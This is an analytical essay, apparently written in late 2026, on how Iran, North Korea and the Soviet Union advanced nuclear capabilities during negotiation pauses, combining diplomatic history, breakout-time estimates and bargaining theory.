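By 2013 Iran was enriching uranium to almost 20 per cent and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and Rouhani had become president. In an overview of the European Union's policy on Iran, Posch credits Catherine Ashton, the EU's foreign policy chief, with leading the talks that produced an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, that November. The deal took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months, and the parties extended it until the final agreement came into operation two years later.

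Iran had to stop enriching in 2003, but the interim deal let it continue, with limits on each part of the work that affected breakout time. Iran stopped enriching above 5 per cent. It agreed to dilute half of its uranium gas enriched to nearly 20 per cent and convert the rest to a solid oxide, which centrifuges cannot enrich. It could replace broken centrifuges but not add to the number running. It also stopped the main work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. In return it received limited sanctions relief, including some of its own frozen money, in instalments.

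Iran could still run the centrifuges already in operation, roughly half of those installed, and continue its existing research on newer models. Its stock of gas enriched to under 5 per cent grew for much of the period because a plant for converting newly enriched gas into oxide started late. But the agreement already required Iran to convert the surplus by each deadline.

The IAEA now reported on the deal monthly, while its ordinary reports on Iran came out quarterly. Its inspectors could make daily visits to Natanz and to Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. They also gained access to centrifuge-parts workshops that Iran had closed to them for years. By July 2014 the agency had confirmed that Iran had diluted or converted all of its gas enriched to nearly 20 per cent, about 209 kilograms.

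The interim deal lengthened Iran's breakout time only modestly. When it was signed, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the minimum would rise to about two months, from between one month and six or seven weeks. Estimates from just before the 2015 agreement were similar, at one to three months. The deal left Iran close to a bomb's worth of material, but it kept the breakout time from shrinking while the parties talked.

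The interim deal probably held better than the suspensions of 2003–05 because the negotiators wrote down both what had to stop and what could continue, and did not leave a key term for someone else to define. Monthly reports also allowed disputes over the terms to come up within weeks. It also helped that both governments wanted a final agreement and that the instalments gave Iran a steady reason to comply.

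### The one-year target

The Obama administration wanted the final agreement to ensure a breakout time of at least a year, to leave enough time to detect a breakout, decide what to do and respond effectively.

An agreement cannot directly set a breakout time, so negotiators limited the factors that determine it. The 2015 deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, all at Natanz. It also capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, down from about ten tonnes of low-enriched material. Halving the number of centrifuges roughly doubles the time needed for the same work, and a smaller stock leaves more work to do.

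The calculation behind the one-year target assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, so it did not account for a secret one. The deal addressed that danger separately by letting inspectors follow uranium from the mines onward and monitor centrifuge production. The calculation also counted only the material for a first bomb, and a government that wanted several weapons before it revealed itself might not rush to make one. The target was therefore useful for estimating warning time at known sites but not for predicting when Iran might have an arsenal.

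### Talks without a freeze, 2018–25

The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year. From July 2019 it exceeded them one at a time, announcing each step: first the size of the stock, then the enrichment level, then research on newer centrifuges and enrichment at Fordow. In January 2021 it resumed enriching to 20 per cent. Iran argued that the deal allowed it to reduce its commitments once another party had stopped meeting its own, but the European parties disagreed.

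In February 2021 Iran also withdrew the extra access it had granted inspectors under the deal. They could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but they could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making. This made official breakout estimates less complete, because Iran might have been storing centrifuges that inspectors hadn't counted.

Talks on restoring the deal opened in Vienna in April 2021 without a halt to enrichment. Less than a week later, an explosion damaged Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and responded by enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. Enrichment gets easier as the level rises, so a state with uranium at 60 per cent has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent.

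The IAEA counted this stock every quarter. It grew from 33 kilograms in February 2022, when the negotiators in Vienna were close to an agreement, to 88 kilograms a year later, after the talks had stalled, and 275 kilograms by February 2025. Unlike at Isfahan in 2003, where the Europeans had been slow to close a gap in the terms, there were no terms to tighten. Each quarter without an agreement gave Iran more to bargain with and brought it closer to breakout.

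Published estimates of breakout time fell accordingly. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than one week. Olli Heinonen had expected the IAEA to need up to two weeks to notice even an unconcealed violation. Daily visits might have shortened that, but not by enough to leave time for a diplomatic response. The American figures exclude the months or more that Iran would need to build a weapon, and they don't cover whether it had decided to build one.

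### The attacks of June 2025

The United States and Iran began new talks in April 2025 and planned a sixth round for 15 June. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations to the agency. That day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the attack nine days later.

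Inspectors had reported no stock of weapons-grade uranium, so the attacks were a response to Iran's ability to break out rather than to a breakout already under way. They took place two days before a scheduled negotiating session. A party to future talks might reasonably conclude that continuing to negotiate will not protect it from attack once its breakout time becomes very short.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The bombing also ended most of the inspections, and Iran has not admitted the IAEA to any of the bombed sites since. The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. By the IAEA's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran has not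 said what became of it. The return of UN sanctions through snapback in September 2025 did not restore the lost inspections.

### War, a memorandum and a missed deadline

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. The fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the fighting further damaged nuclear sites. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reported that by early June negotiators had narrowed the nuclear dispute to four issues: limits on enrichment, the uranium stock, the dismantling of key sites, and short-notice inspections. New attacks that month then threatened to end the talks.

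The two governments nevertheless signed a memorandum of understanding on 18 June. American officials had read a draft to journalists the day before. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that the draft called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while Washington would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. The memorandum gave the parties 60 days, until 17 August, to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the deadline.

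Dilution would have lengthened breakout time, as it did in 2014. Inspectors measured the material before and after dilution in 2014, but in 2026 they had not seen Iran's material for a year. If Iran had announced in August that it had diluted all of it, no outsider could have verified the claim.

Since then both governments have lowered their expectations. On 12 November President Trump told Vice President Vance, who had played a part in the negotiations, to focus on crime and corruption at home, and said the United States did not need a deal. The Arms Control Association thinks he is also unlikely to escalate, because he would face opposition from both parties (*Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in early December that Iran had never left the negotiating table, but that Washington must first meet seven demands or take steps to build confidence.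 The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that the enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

### What inspectors no longer know

In September 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not determine the current size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In the quarter before the board's November meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in Iran. Murphy reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says the attacks caused the dispute.

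The IAEA is most worried about Isfahan. In a report of 13 November, it said it did not know the exact location or condition of the enrichment plant declared in June 2025, or whether the plant held nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network that the attackers had targeted. The agency has also seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran is thought to keep its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The Arms Control Association presumes the agency fears Iran is moving some of this material to the new plant. The traffic is weak evidence of that, since it could equally be for repairs or for protecting the tunnels from another attack.

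This also means nobody can now produce a breakout estimate like those of 2015 or 2025. Analysts based those estimates on the IAEA's figures for Iran's uranium and working centrifuges, and the agency no longer has current figures for either. Anyone making an estimate in December 2026 would have to guess how much of the 440.9 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium survived, whether Iran can get at it, and whether it has centrifuges ready to run. Breakout could still take only weeks if Iran has several hundred working centrifuges, but if it has none, it would have to rebuild some before the uranium could bring it any closer to a bomb.

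## North Korea: freezes that left another route open

North Korea stopped making plutonium in 1994 and left its plutonium plants idle, under inspection, for eight years. During that time it secretly began acquiring the means to enrich uranium, which the freeze did not cover. In 2018 it stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles but kept making material for bombs. Both cases involve displacement, in which effort moves from a frozen activity to one the freeze does not cover. The 1994 freeze left out a whole second way of getting a bomb, a wider gap than in Iran's 2003 suspension, which left out one plant on that country's path to a bomb.

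### The plutonium freeze of 1994

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch from the fuel of its small reactor at Yongbyon, but inspectors found signs of several batches. When they asked to see suspect sites in early 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor in a way that kept the IAEA from working out how much plutonium it had made earlier. The United States was considering sanctions and military action when former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June and restarted talks. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

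*A technical and political history of North Korea's nuclear program* (Hecker, Carlin and Serbin, 2018) lists the five facilities North Korea agreed to freeze: the small reactor, the plant that extracted plutonium from its fuel, the factory that made the fuel, and two much larger reactors still under construction. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously, sealed key equipment and monitored some of it remotely. In return, the United States promised two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, according to KEDO, the international consortium formed to supply them.

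North Korea made no plutonium from 1995 to 2002. The freeze on construction of the two larger reactors mattered even more, because the CIA had estimated that together they could produce enough plutonium for dozens of weapons a year. Construction never resumed, and in 2006 North Korean officials told Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that they had abandoned both reactors.

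The freeze left about 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, in a cooling pool at Yongbyon. North Korea did not have to ship them abroad until a later stage, before the light-water reactors were finished. American technicians spent four years packing the rods into steel canisters to keep them from corroding.

That schedule made American delays more damaging. *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy* (Wertz, 2018) describes a Congress that disliked the agreement and was slow to pay for the oil, so shipments arrived late. Work on the light-water reactors also went slowly, partly because the project was unusual. The two governments never opened the diplomatic offices they had planned in each other's capitals. North Korea therefore had real grounds for complaint, and the fuel rods were still in the country.

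### Enrichment outside the freeze

North Korea had done a little centrifuge research before 1994 but had prioritized plutonium. According to Hecker and colleagues, the centrifuge work stayed minimal until about 1996. It then grew through contact with A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology to several countries. Around 1998 Khan reportedly supplied about two dozen centrifuges, and North Korean technicians later trained at his laboratory. The work probably took place away from Yongbyon, where foreign inspectors and technicians were present.

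The timing suggests that the freeze pushed North Korea toward enrichment, but does not prove it. The enrichment program grew after the freeze, but also after Khan offered help, which North Korea might have accepted anyway. Pakistan's prime minister had delivered centrifuge information to Pyongyang in 1993, before the freeze. And when North Korea restarted its plutonium plants in 2003, it kept working on enrichment, so it evidently wanted both. The freeze probably made enrichment more attractive without being the only reason North Korea pursued it.

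North Korea's work in Syria may be a second case of displacement. With reactor construction halted at home, a North Korean design and manufacturing team worked on a plutonium reactor in Syria from about 2001 until Israel destroyed it in 2007, before it had started up. This kept the team's skills in use for six years, and the inspection arrangements at Yongbyon could not have revealed it.

American intelligence looked for secret nuclear work during the freeze but focused mainly on the wrong site. In 1998 it suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team inspected the site in 1999 and found no sign of nuclear use. Intelligence agencies had also begun to notice North Korean purchases related to enrichment. The Clinton administration did not confront North Korea about them because it lacked evidence it could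 act on and the effort looked small.

The freeze did not cover enrichment, but in an earlier declaration with South Korea, North Korea had promised not to possess enrichment facilities. Enrichment was therefore not a permitted advance like Iran's construction at Isfahan. Read strictly, the promise might not have ruled out buying parts and training staff, but North Korea did both in secret, and they were early steps towards a sneak-out.

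### The accusation of 2002 and the end of the freeze

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang to confront the government about enrichment. He had instructions to state the American position and leave. The North Korean negotiator reportedly acknowledged the American claims, asserted a right to nuclear weapons and hinted that the matter was negotiable. Washington took this as an admission. North Korea later denied having an enrichment programme and denied having admitted to one.

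The United States was right that an enrichment effort existed. Its technicians later found traces of highly enriched uranium on samples and documents that North Korea had handed over. In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker and two Stanford colleagues a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon. Hecker concluded that the North must have learned to run them at a hidden site first.

It is less clear how far the effort had got by 2002. Hecker and colleagues think even in 2005 North Korea probably had only one or two working groups of centrifuges and very little enriched uranium. They reconstructed much of this history afterwards and mark many steps as "likely", so a hidden plant could have been further along. Still, no outsider saw a plant until eight years after the accusation, which suggests enrichment was not an immediate danger in 2002.

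In November 2002, under American pressure, KEDO suspended the oil shipments. Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader, sent a message seeking to repair relations, but the White House rejected it. North Korea told the IAEA inspectors to leave in late December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted the reactor. By the end of June it had finished extracting about 25 kilograms of plutonium from the 8,000 rods, enough for roughly four simple bombs.

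North Korea announced what it was doing, so detection took no time. But the six months it needed were too short to negotiate a solution. The first talks with China and the United States took place in April 2003, and the wider Six Party Talks did not produce even a statement of principles until September 2005. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The Bush administration had reason not to keep paying for a freeze while North Korea built another route to a bomb. But stopping the oil shipments did not stop the enrichment, and it removed much of North Korea's incentive to leave the fuel rods alone.

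### Two later attempts

North Korea shut Yongbyon again in July 2007 under a deal reached in the Six Party Talks, and let IAEA inspectors and American technicians return. It disabled equipment and blew up the reactor's cooling tower, but probably continued its enrichment work elsewhere. In June 2008 it submitted a declaration that covered plutonium but omitted enrichment, and the talks broke down over how to verify what was missing. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and they have not been back.

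The "Leap Day" deal of 29 February 2012 would have closed more of the gap. North Korea promised to suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and all nuclear activity at Yongbyon, including enrichment, and to readmit the IAEA. Within weeks it announced a satellite launch, which uses much of the same technology as a long-range missile. It argued that satellite launches were different and that it had never promised to stop them. Washington disagreed and cancelled the deal after the launch in April. Hecker and colleagues consider the deal an important lost opportunity, although they accept that some enrichment could have continued at hidden sites.

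### The testing moratorium of 2018

In September 2017 North Korea carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test, with a yield of 200 to 250 kilotons. In November it launched a missile that appeared able to reach anywhere in the continental United States. Kim Jong Un declared the country's nuclear force complete, and in his New Year speech he indicated that it would move from testing to mass-producing warheads and missiles.

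In April 2018 Kim announced that North Korea no longer needed to test nuclear weapons or long-range missiles and would close its test site. He declared this moratorium unilaterally, with no inspection. It did not cover the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, the building of warheads, or shorter-range missiles, although North Korea launched no missiles at all that year. In May North Korea blew up some of the test site's entrances in front of foreign journalists but did not admit technical experts. Snyder (2018) warned in *North Korean Missile Tests* that such steps might be easy to reverse. When Kim met President Trump in Singapore in June, they agreed to work towards denuclearisation but set no limit on production.

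*Key Takeaways from 2018 update of North Korea nuclear history study* (Hecker, Carlin and Serbin, 2019) estimated from satellite images of Yongbyon and other evidence that North Korea might have made enough material in 2018 for five to seven more weapons, on top of roughly 30. American government estimates of the total at the time ranged from 20 to 60 devices, a spread much larger than the increase in 2018.

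Even so, they concluded that the threat had fallen. In *North Korea in 2018*, an interview published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Hecker said that North Korea had been rapidly improving the power and reach of its weapons in 2017, and that the end of testing stopped that advance. He was not surprised that production continued, because no negotiated agreement required it to stop.

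*North Korea's Fissile Material Production*, from the specialist website 38 North, gives production much more weight. It argues that testing comes near the end of a weapons programme and loses value once the designs work, so only a verified end to production can cap an arsenal. The two arguments are about different parts of the programme. Six nuclear tests had probably given North Korea at least one design it could copy, so more material meant more bombs of that design. But it had not yet shown that a warhead on a long-range missile could survive re-entry, and it could not easily find out without flight tests.

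### Hanoi and the return to testing

Before his second summit with Kim, in Hanoi in February 2019, Trump said he was in no hurry as long as North Korea was not testing. Kim offered to dismantle all the plants at Yongbyon that made plutonium and enriched uranium, with American experts present. Trump said Kim wanted all sanctions lifted in return, but North Korea's foreign minister said Kim had asked for relief from five Security Council resolutions of 2016 and 2017, according to Kile's *North Korean–United States nuclear diplomacy*. The American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, also pointed to suspected production sites outside Yongbyon. The summit ended without an agreement.

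The offer would have halted plutonium production and the one enrichment plant outsiders had seen, but not any hidden plants. According to 38 North's article, satellite images and other remote monitoring give outsiders some idea of whether the reactor is running, but outsiders cannot use them to check a halt to enrichment without North Korea's cooperation. The article still described the all-or-nothing American position as a mistake, because the United States gave up a chance to start capping production.

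In May 2019 North Korea resumed short-range missile tests, including several new types. The tests violated Security Council resolutions but not Kim's moratorium. At the end of the year he said he was no longer bound by it, though he did not formally end it.

*North Korea Continues Uranium Enrichment* (Masterson, 2020) summarises a September 2020 IAEA report that found signs of continuing uranium enrichment at Yongbyon. The reactor there had been idle since December 2018, and the agency saw no sign that North Korea had extracted plutonium in the past year. Without inspectors on site, it could not confirm any of this or estimate how much uranium North Korea had enriched.

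In January 2021 Kim set out a five-year plan for new weapons, including solid-fuelled long-range missiles, which crews can prepare for launch more quickly. North Korea ended the moratorium in March 2022 by firing its first intercontinental missile since 2017. It flew a solid-fuelled one in 2023 and a larger model in October 2024. North Korea probably did much of the design work during the moratorium, just as Soviet scientists had prepared tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

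### The programme in 2026

North Korea has since expanded enrichment at more than one site. In September 2026 the IAEA reported a new building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, and an expanded annex operating at Kangson, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). In November its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that North Korea had also extended the original Yongbyon plant, finishing at least the exterior in about six weeks. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) adds that a South Korean minister said in 2025 that four enrichment plants were running every day.

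Grossi expects a significant increase in capacity but said in April that it was hard to calculate without a visit (Euronews, 2026). A visit looks unlikely because North Korea's mission in Vienna has said that the IAEA has no legal right to interfere in a nuclear-armed state, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. Trump said in November that he wanted to meet Kim again, but North Korea had not responded. Kim has said he could return to talks if Washington drops its "hostile policy" and respects North Korea's nuclear status.

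### Compared with no freeze

Without the Agreed Framework, North Korea could have extracted the plutonium from its fuel rods in 1994 instead of 2003. The small reactor could make nearly 6 kilograms a year, so eight more years of steady operation would have produced up to 48 kilograms, enough for about eight simple bombs. The two larger reactors could have added far more. The freeze prevented all of that production in exchange for late oil shipments and two unfinished reactors. But it did not remove the rods, and its inspectors could not track the enrichment effort. By 2017, Hecker estimated North Korea's stock at 20 to 40 kilograms of plutonium and 250 to 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Most of that uranium dates from after the freeze collapsed, so it would be wrong to blame the freeze for it.

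The testing moratorium achieved less, but the United States also conceded less, suspending some military exercises with South Korea while keeping its sanctions in place. In exchange, North Korea went more than four years without an intercontinental missile test, which probably delayed improvements that needed flight data. The moratorium had no evident effect on the supply of bomb material. Multiplying the Stanford estimate by four would not give a reliable total for the whole period, because the reactor stopped at the end of 2018 and nobody outside North Korea knows how much uranium the country enriched after that.

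## Why a party advances while it negotiates

The Soviet Union, Iran and North Korea all moved closer to new or better weapons while part of their work was on hold. The argument that any government in their position would do the same runs as follows:

1. A pause leaves some useful activity free, or out of the other side's sight.
2. Progress in that activity helps a party whether the talks succeed or fail.
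3. The expected cost of discovery is smaller than the gain.
4. Therefore a party will advance while it negotiates.

The conclusion follows only if the government weighs costs and gains and acts as a single body. Each premise holds in only some pauses.

### Work that the terms leave free

Negotiators rarely forbid all useful work, and sometimes they permit some of it on purpose. The partial test ban of 1963 was a treaty rather than a pause, but American officials were unusually open about this. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the ban might even increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the treaty still allowed. Scoville (1977), a former American arms control official, wrote that Kennedy had to permit extensive underground testing to win support for the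 treaty, and that Moscow probably faced similar pressures.

The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze missile launchers but left much of the technology unrestricted. In 1985 the strategist Thomas Schelling complained that negotiators kept arguing over numbers of weapons while accuracy, readiness and speed of delivery improved.

An activity that a deal leaves unrestricted tempts a party only if the party can gain from it. The research that Iran's interim deal of 2013–15 left unrestricted could not shorten breakout time quickly.

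### Talking without wanting an agreement

Fred Iklé gave the classic account of how talks can benefit a party that doesn't want them to succeed. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), he called these benefits side effects and included among them intelligence about the other side, propaganda, influence on third parties, and time. *Diplomatic Negotiation* cites Iklé for two uses of that time, preparing for war and holding off an opponent's attack until attacking no longer looks attractive. A state that builds during a pause may be using the time for either purpose.

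Iklé also argued that the other side keeps negotiating because governments fear that a refusal will offend their parliaments, their allies or the public, who may judge the matter superficially. Some therefore "value the act of negotiating as the Pharisee values prayer", in a passage that the political scientist Eric Min quotes in *Words of War*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Tools of Statecraft* (2008) concludes from Iklé that negotiators must keep judging whether the other side wants an agreement or only the side effects of negotiating, because its motives can change.

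Both sides can value negotiations for effects other than an agreement. A Cold War paper published by the Nautilus Institute (2012) argues that the Geneva talks on nuclear and space weapons reassured Western publics, while Moscow used them to divide Western governments. As long as no agreement was in sight, Western leaders did not have to decide whether to trust the Soviet Union.

Min adds the idea of a reversion outcome, which is what a party can expect if the talks fail. The better that outcome, the more easily a party can refuse poor terms. An advance improves the reversion outcome, so it can benefit the party even if the talks succeed. In Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to give up an enrichment plant that North Korea did not have when it accepted the 1994 freeze.

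Min's theory is about talks during wars and may not apply neatly to pauses. It predicts that warring sides will negotiate more sincerely once fighting has shown who is likely to win. A pause involves no fighting, and a halt to testing removes some of the evidence of what each side can do. If the theory applies, insincerity should be harder to rule out during a pause than late in a war.

### How the other side may react

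The claim that an advance helps whether the talks succeed or fail assumes the other side will not react. In practice, the other side may build up too, attack, or walk away from the talks.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines how states match each other's build-ups. The dilemma is that much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less safe, even if it only wants to keep what it has. Jervis compared the problem to two games in which each player can cooperate or defect. In the stag hunt, both players prefer mutual cooperation, but each will defect if it expects the other to. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, and defection is the only rational choice in a single round. Cooperation becomes possible if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely.

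A pause is a stag hunt if both sides would rather have a mutual halt than a lead, and a prisoner's dilemma if each would rather have the lead. An outsider may not be able to tell which it is, since a state may keep building either because it is afraid or because it wants the lead. Planners can also misjudge their own situation. Jervis cites a 1903 memorandum in which the British army considered what would happen if Britain built a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, if Russia did, and if both did. The army favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would.

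According to Jervis, fear of being exploited is the main cause of the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly bring catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to the response window in a pause. A party that could still respond to an advance months after discovering it has less need to advance as a precaution, and its restraint gives the other side less to fear.

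An attack is the more dangerous reaction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when they could instead divide what war destroys. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Its rival may therefore strike first, even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime.

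Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power must be. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war is *p* now and *p* + Δ later, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of whatever is in dispute. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state does better to fight now when

*Δ(1 − d) > d.*

For example, suppose the rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war now, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If the declining state fights now, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the remaining four-fifths, which gives it an expected 48 per cent of the original prize. If it waits until the rising state's chance reaches 70 per cent, it must concede the 56 per cent that the rising state could then expect from a war, and it keeps only 44 per cent. It therefore does better to attack. If the rising state's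 chance would reach only 60 per cent, the declining state would keep 52 per cent by waiting, so it does better to negotiate.

A shift in power is dangerous only if it is large and rapid. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works the same way, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the next chance to strike.

The two theories imply different remedies. The security dilemma gets worse when states are unsure of each other's motives, so inspection and openness can ease it. Fearon's commitment problem arises even when both sides understand each other perfectly. Inspectors might confirm that a state has kept every promise while the work it is still permitted to do shifts the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and argues that commitment problems in particular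 would create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state came close to building it.

Fearon also notes that a rising state may benefit from giving up some of its new strength, because doing so can save it from attack. This contradicts the conclusion that a party will always advance.

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 fit the commitment problem only loosely. Iran's breakout time had already been very short for more than two years, so the shift in power does not explain the timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the war with Iran as a shift from trying to change adversaries' motives through diplomacy to destroying their means by force. Governments that accept this reading will expect a visible advance to bring a harsher response than it did in 2003. Some may hold back, while others may hide their advances better.

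Even if no one attacks it, a party that advances can lose an agreement it values. North Korea, for example, lost the Agreed Framework partly because of its enrichment effort.

### Whether discovery costs enough

A hypothetical calculation shows how the value of a settlement affects the decision to advance. Suppose a settlement is worth 30 units to a party, and a secret advance is worth 2 more if the talks succeed and 10 if they fail. There is a 50% chance that the other side discovers the advance. If it does, the talks end and it matches the advance, which cancels the gain.

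If the talks have an even chance of success, an undiscovered advance is worth 6 on average. The party has a one-in-two chance of avoiding discovery, so the expected gain is 3. If the advance is discovered, the party loses its chance of a settlement, which is worth 15, so the expected loss is 7.5 and the party should hold back. If the chance of success falls to 20 per cent, the expected gain rises to 4.2 and the expected loss falls to 3, so the party should advance. With these numbers, advancing becomes the better choice when the chance of success falls below about one in four.

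Pessimism about the talks can therefore lead a party to advance, which ruins them. A party that loses hope in the talks has more use for a head start and less to lose if its advance is discovered. A rival that expects the party to advance has reason to lose hope as well.

A party may also face little penalty when its work is discovered if the terms allowed the work. When the European governments saw Iran finishing the Isfahan plant, they could renegotiate the terms but had no breach to punish. The Soviet Union faced heavier consequences for its tests in 1961, because the Americans responded with their own series and Kennedy ruled out another halt without inspections.

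The calculation can differ between parties to the same pause. Kennedy expected any large test preparations to become public, while Khrushchev could hide his. McDonnell concludes from three early Cold War cases that nuclear cooperation between great powers lasts longer when cheating is hard to hide, leaders look years ahead, and neither side worries much about relative gains. Those conditions raise the chance of discovery, the value of a settlement, or both, and lower the value of a head start.

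### Four motives

A party that advances while it negotiates may be deceiving the other side, insuring itself against the talks failing, seeking leverage, or simply letting its institutions continue their work. The progress may look the same in each case, so evidence about the motive has to come from how the party decided on the work, whom it told, and what it did when it received a good offer.

| Motive | Decision to do the work | Openness | Reaction to a good offer |
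|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | Part of the plan for entering the talks | Hides the work and gives false assurances | Finds reasons to delay or refuse |
| Insurance | Follows growing doubt about the talks, and stops short of the last step | Often keeps quiet | Stops, and may undo the work |
| Leverage | Timed to the negotiations | Makes sure the other side notices | Trades the work away |
| Default | Made before the pause, with no new order since | Varies, often from inattention | Continues until someone orders a stop |

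Fearon's work on bargaining helps explain how advancing can give a party leverage. Governments have reasons to exaggerate their strength and resolve, so their words alone are not convincing. Their statements are more credible when backed by an action that requires some sacrifice, and Fearon lists building weapons as one such action. Iran's announced steps after 2019 fit this pattern, but North Korea's secret centrifuge purchases in the 1990s do not, because an advance gives no leverage if the other side doesn't know about it.

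A party can keep advancing without any strategy, because its engineers have contracts and schedules and will continue until someone gives and enforces an order to stop. Domestic politics can strengthen this tendency. Jervis observes that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake. Cameron finds that successive American administrations modernised their nuclear forces partly to satisfy sceptics at home and reassure allies that arms control had not weakened American protection. A foreign government watching this might have suspected deceit, even though the new weapons were partly a concession to win support for the agreements.

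The Soviet preparations for the 1961 tests look more like insurance than deceit because they apparently began well before the decision to test, although Khrushchev's assurance in Vienna leaves some doubt. Isfahan is harder to classify. Iran had begun the plant before the talks, which suggests that work continued by default. Rouhani's speech presented the plant's completion as deliberate, but a leader claiming credit at home has reason to describe work that merely continued as a planned strategy.

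A government can have more than one motive. A weapons laboratory may continue its work from habit while the foreign ministry wants a bargaining chip and the leader wants insurance. The best evidence of motive is usually internal records, which historians obtain decades too late to guide a response. A negotiator can test sooner whether the new capability is a bargaining chip by making a serious offer in exchange for giving it up, although a refusal might only mean that the offer was too low.

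### Pauses that ended differently

The test moratorium of 1958–61, Iran's first suspension and North Korea's freeze are famous largely because they went badly. We cannot tell from such cases alone how often pauses fail, or whether the features they share caused the failures, since successful pauses may share them too. McDonnell deliberately chose one success, one failure and one case that began well and then collapsed. Two later halts to nuclear testing provide a similar check.

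Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that the Soviet Union had just completed an intensive series and that the United States needed to test to keep its weapons reliable. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the Americans carried out more than 20 tests. From July 1986 he let scientists from an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, operate seismic instruments near the Semipalatinsk test site.

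In December 1986 the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test took place on 3 February, and the Soviet Union exploded its own device 23 days later, so it had evidently stayed close to ready throughout the halt. As in 1961, the halt did not forbid preparation. But this time the Soviet government gave clear warning, and the United States had no readiness to recover because it had never stopped testing. In Jervis's terms, the Soviet Union had accepted the exploited position for 18 months. It could do so because it already had a large, well-tested arsenal that a few more American tests could not endanger.

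Only one side halted in this case, and formal talks on testing did not begin until November 1987, so it was hardly a full negotiation pause. It is still useful evidence that a government can leave an apparent advantage unused for a long time when it wants a political result.

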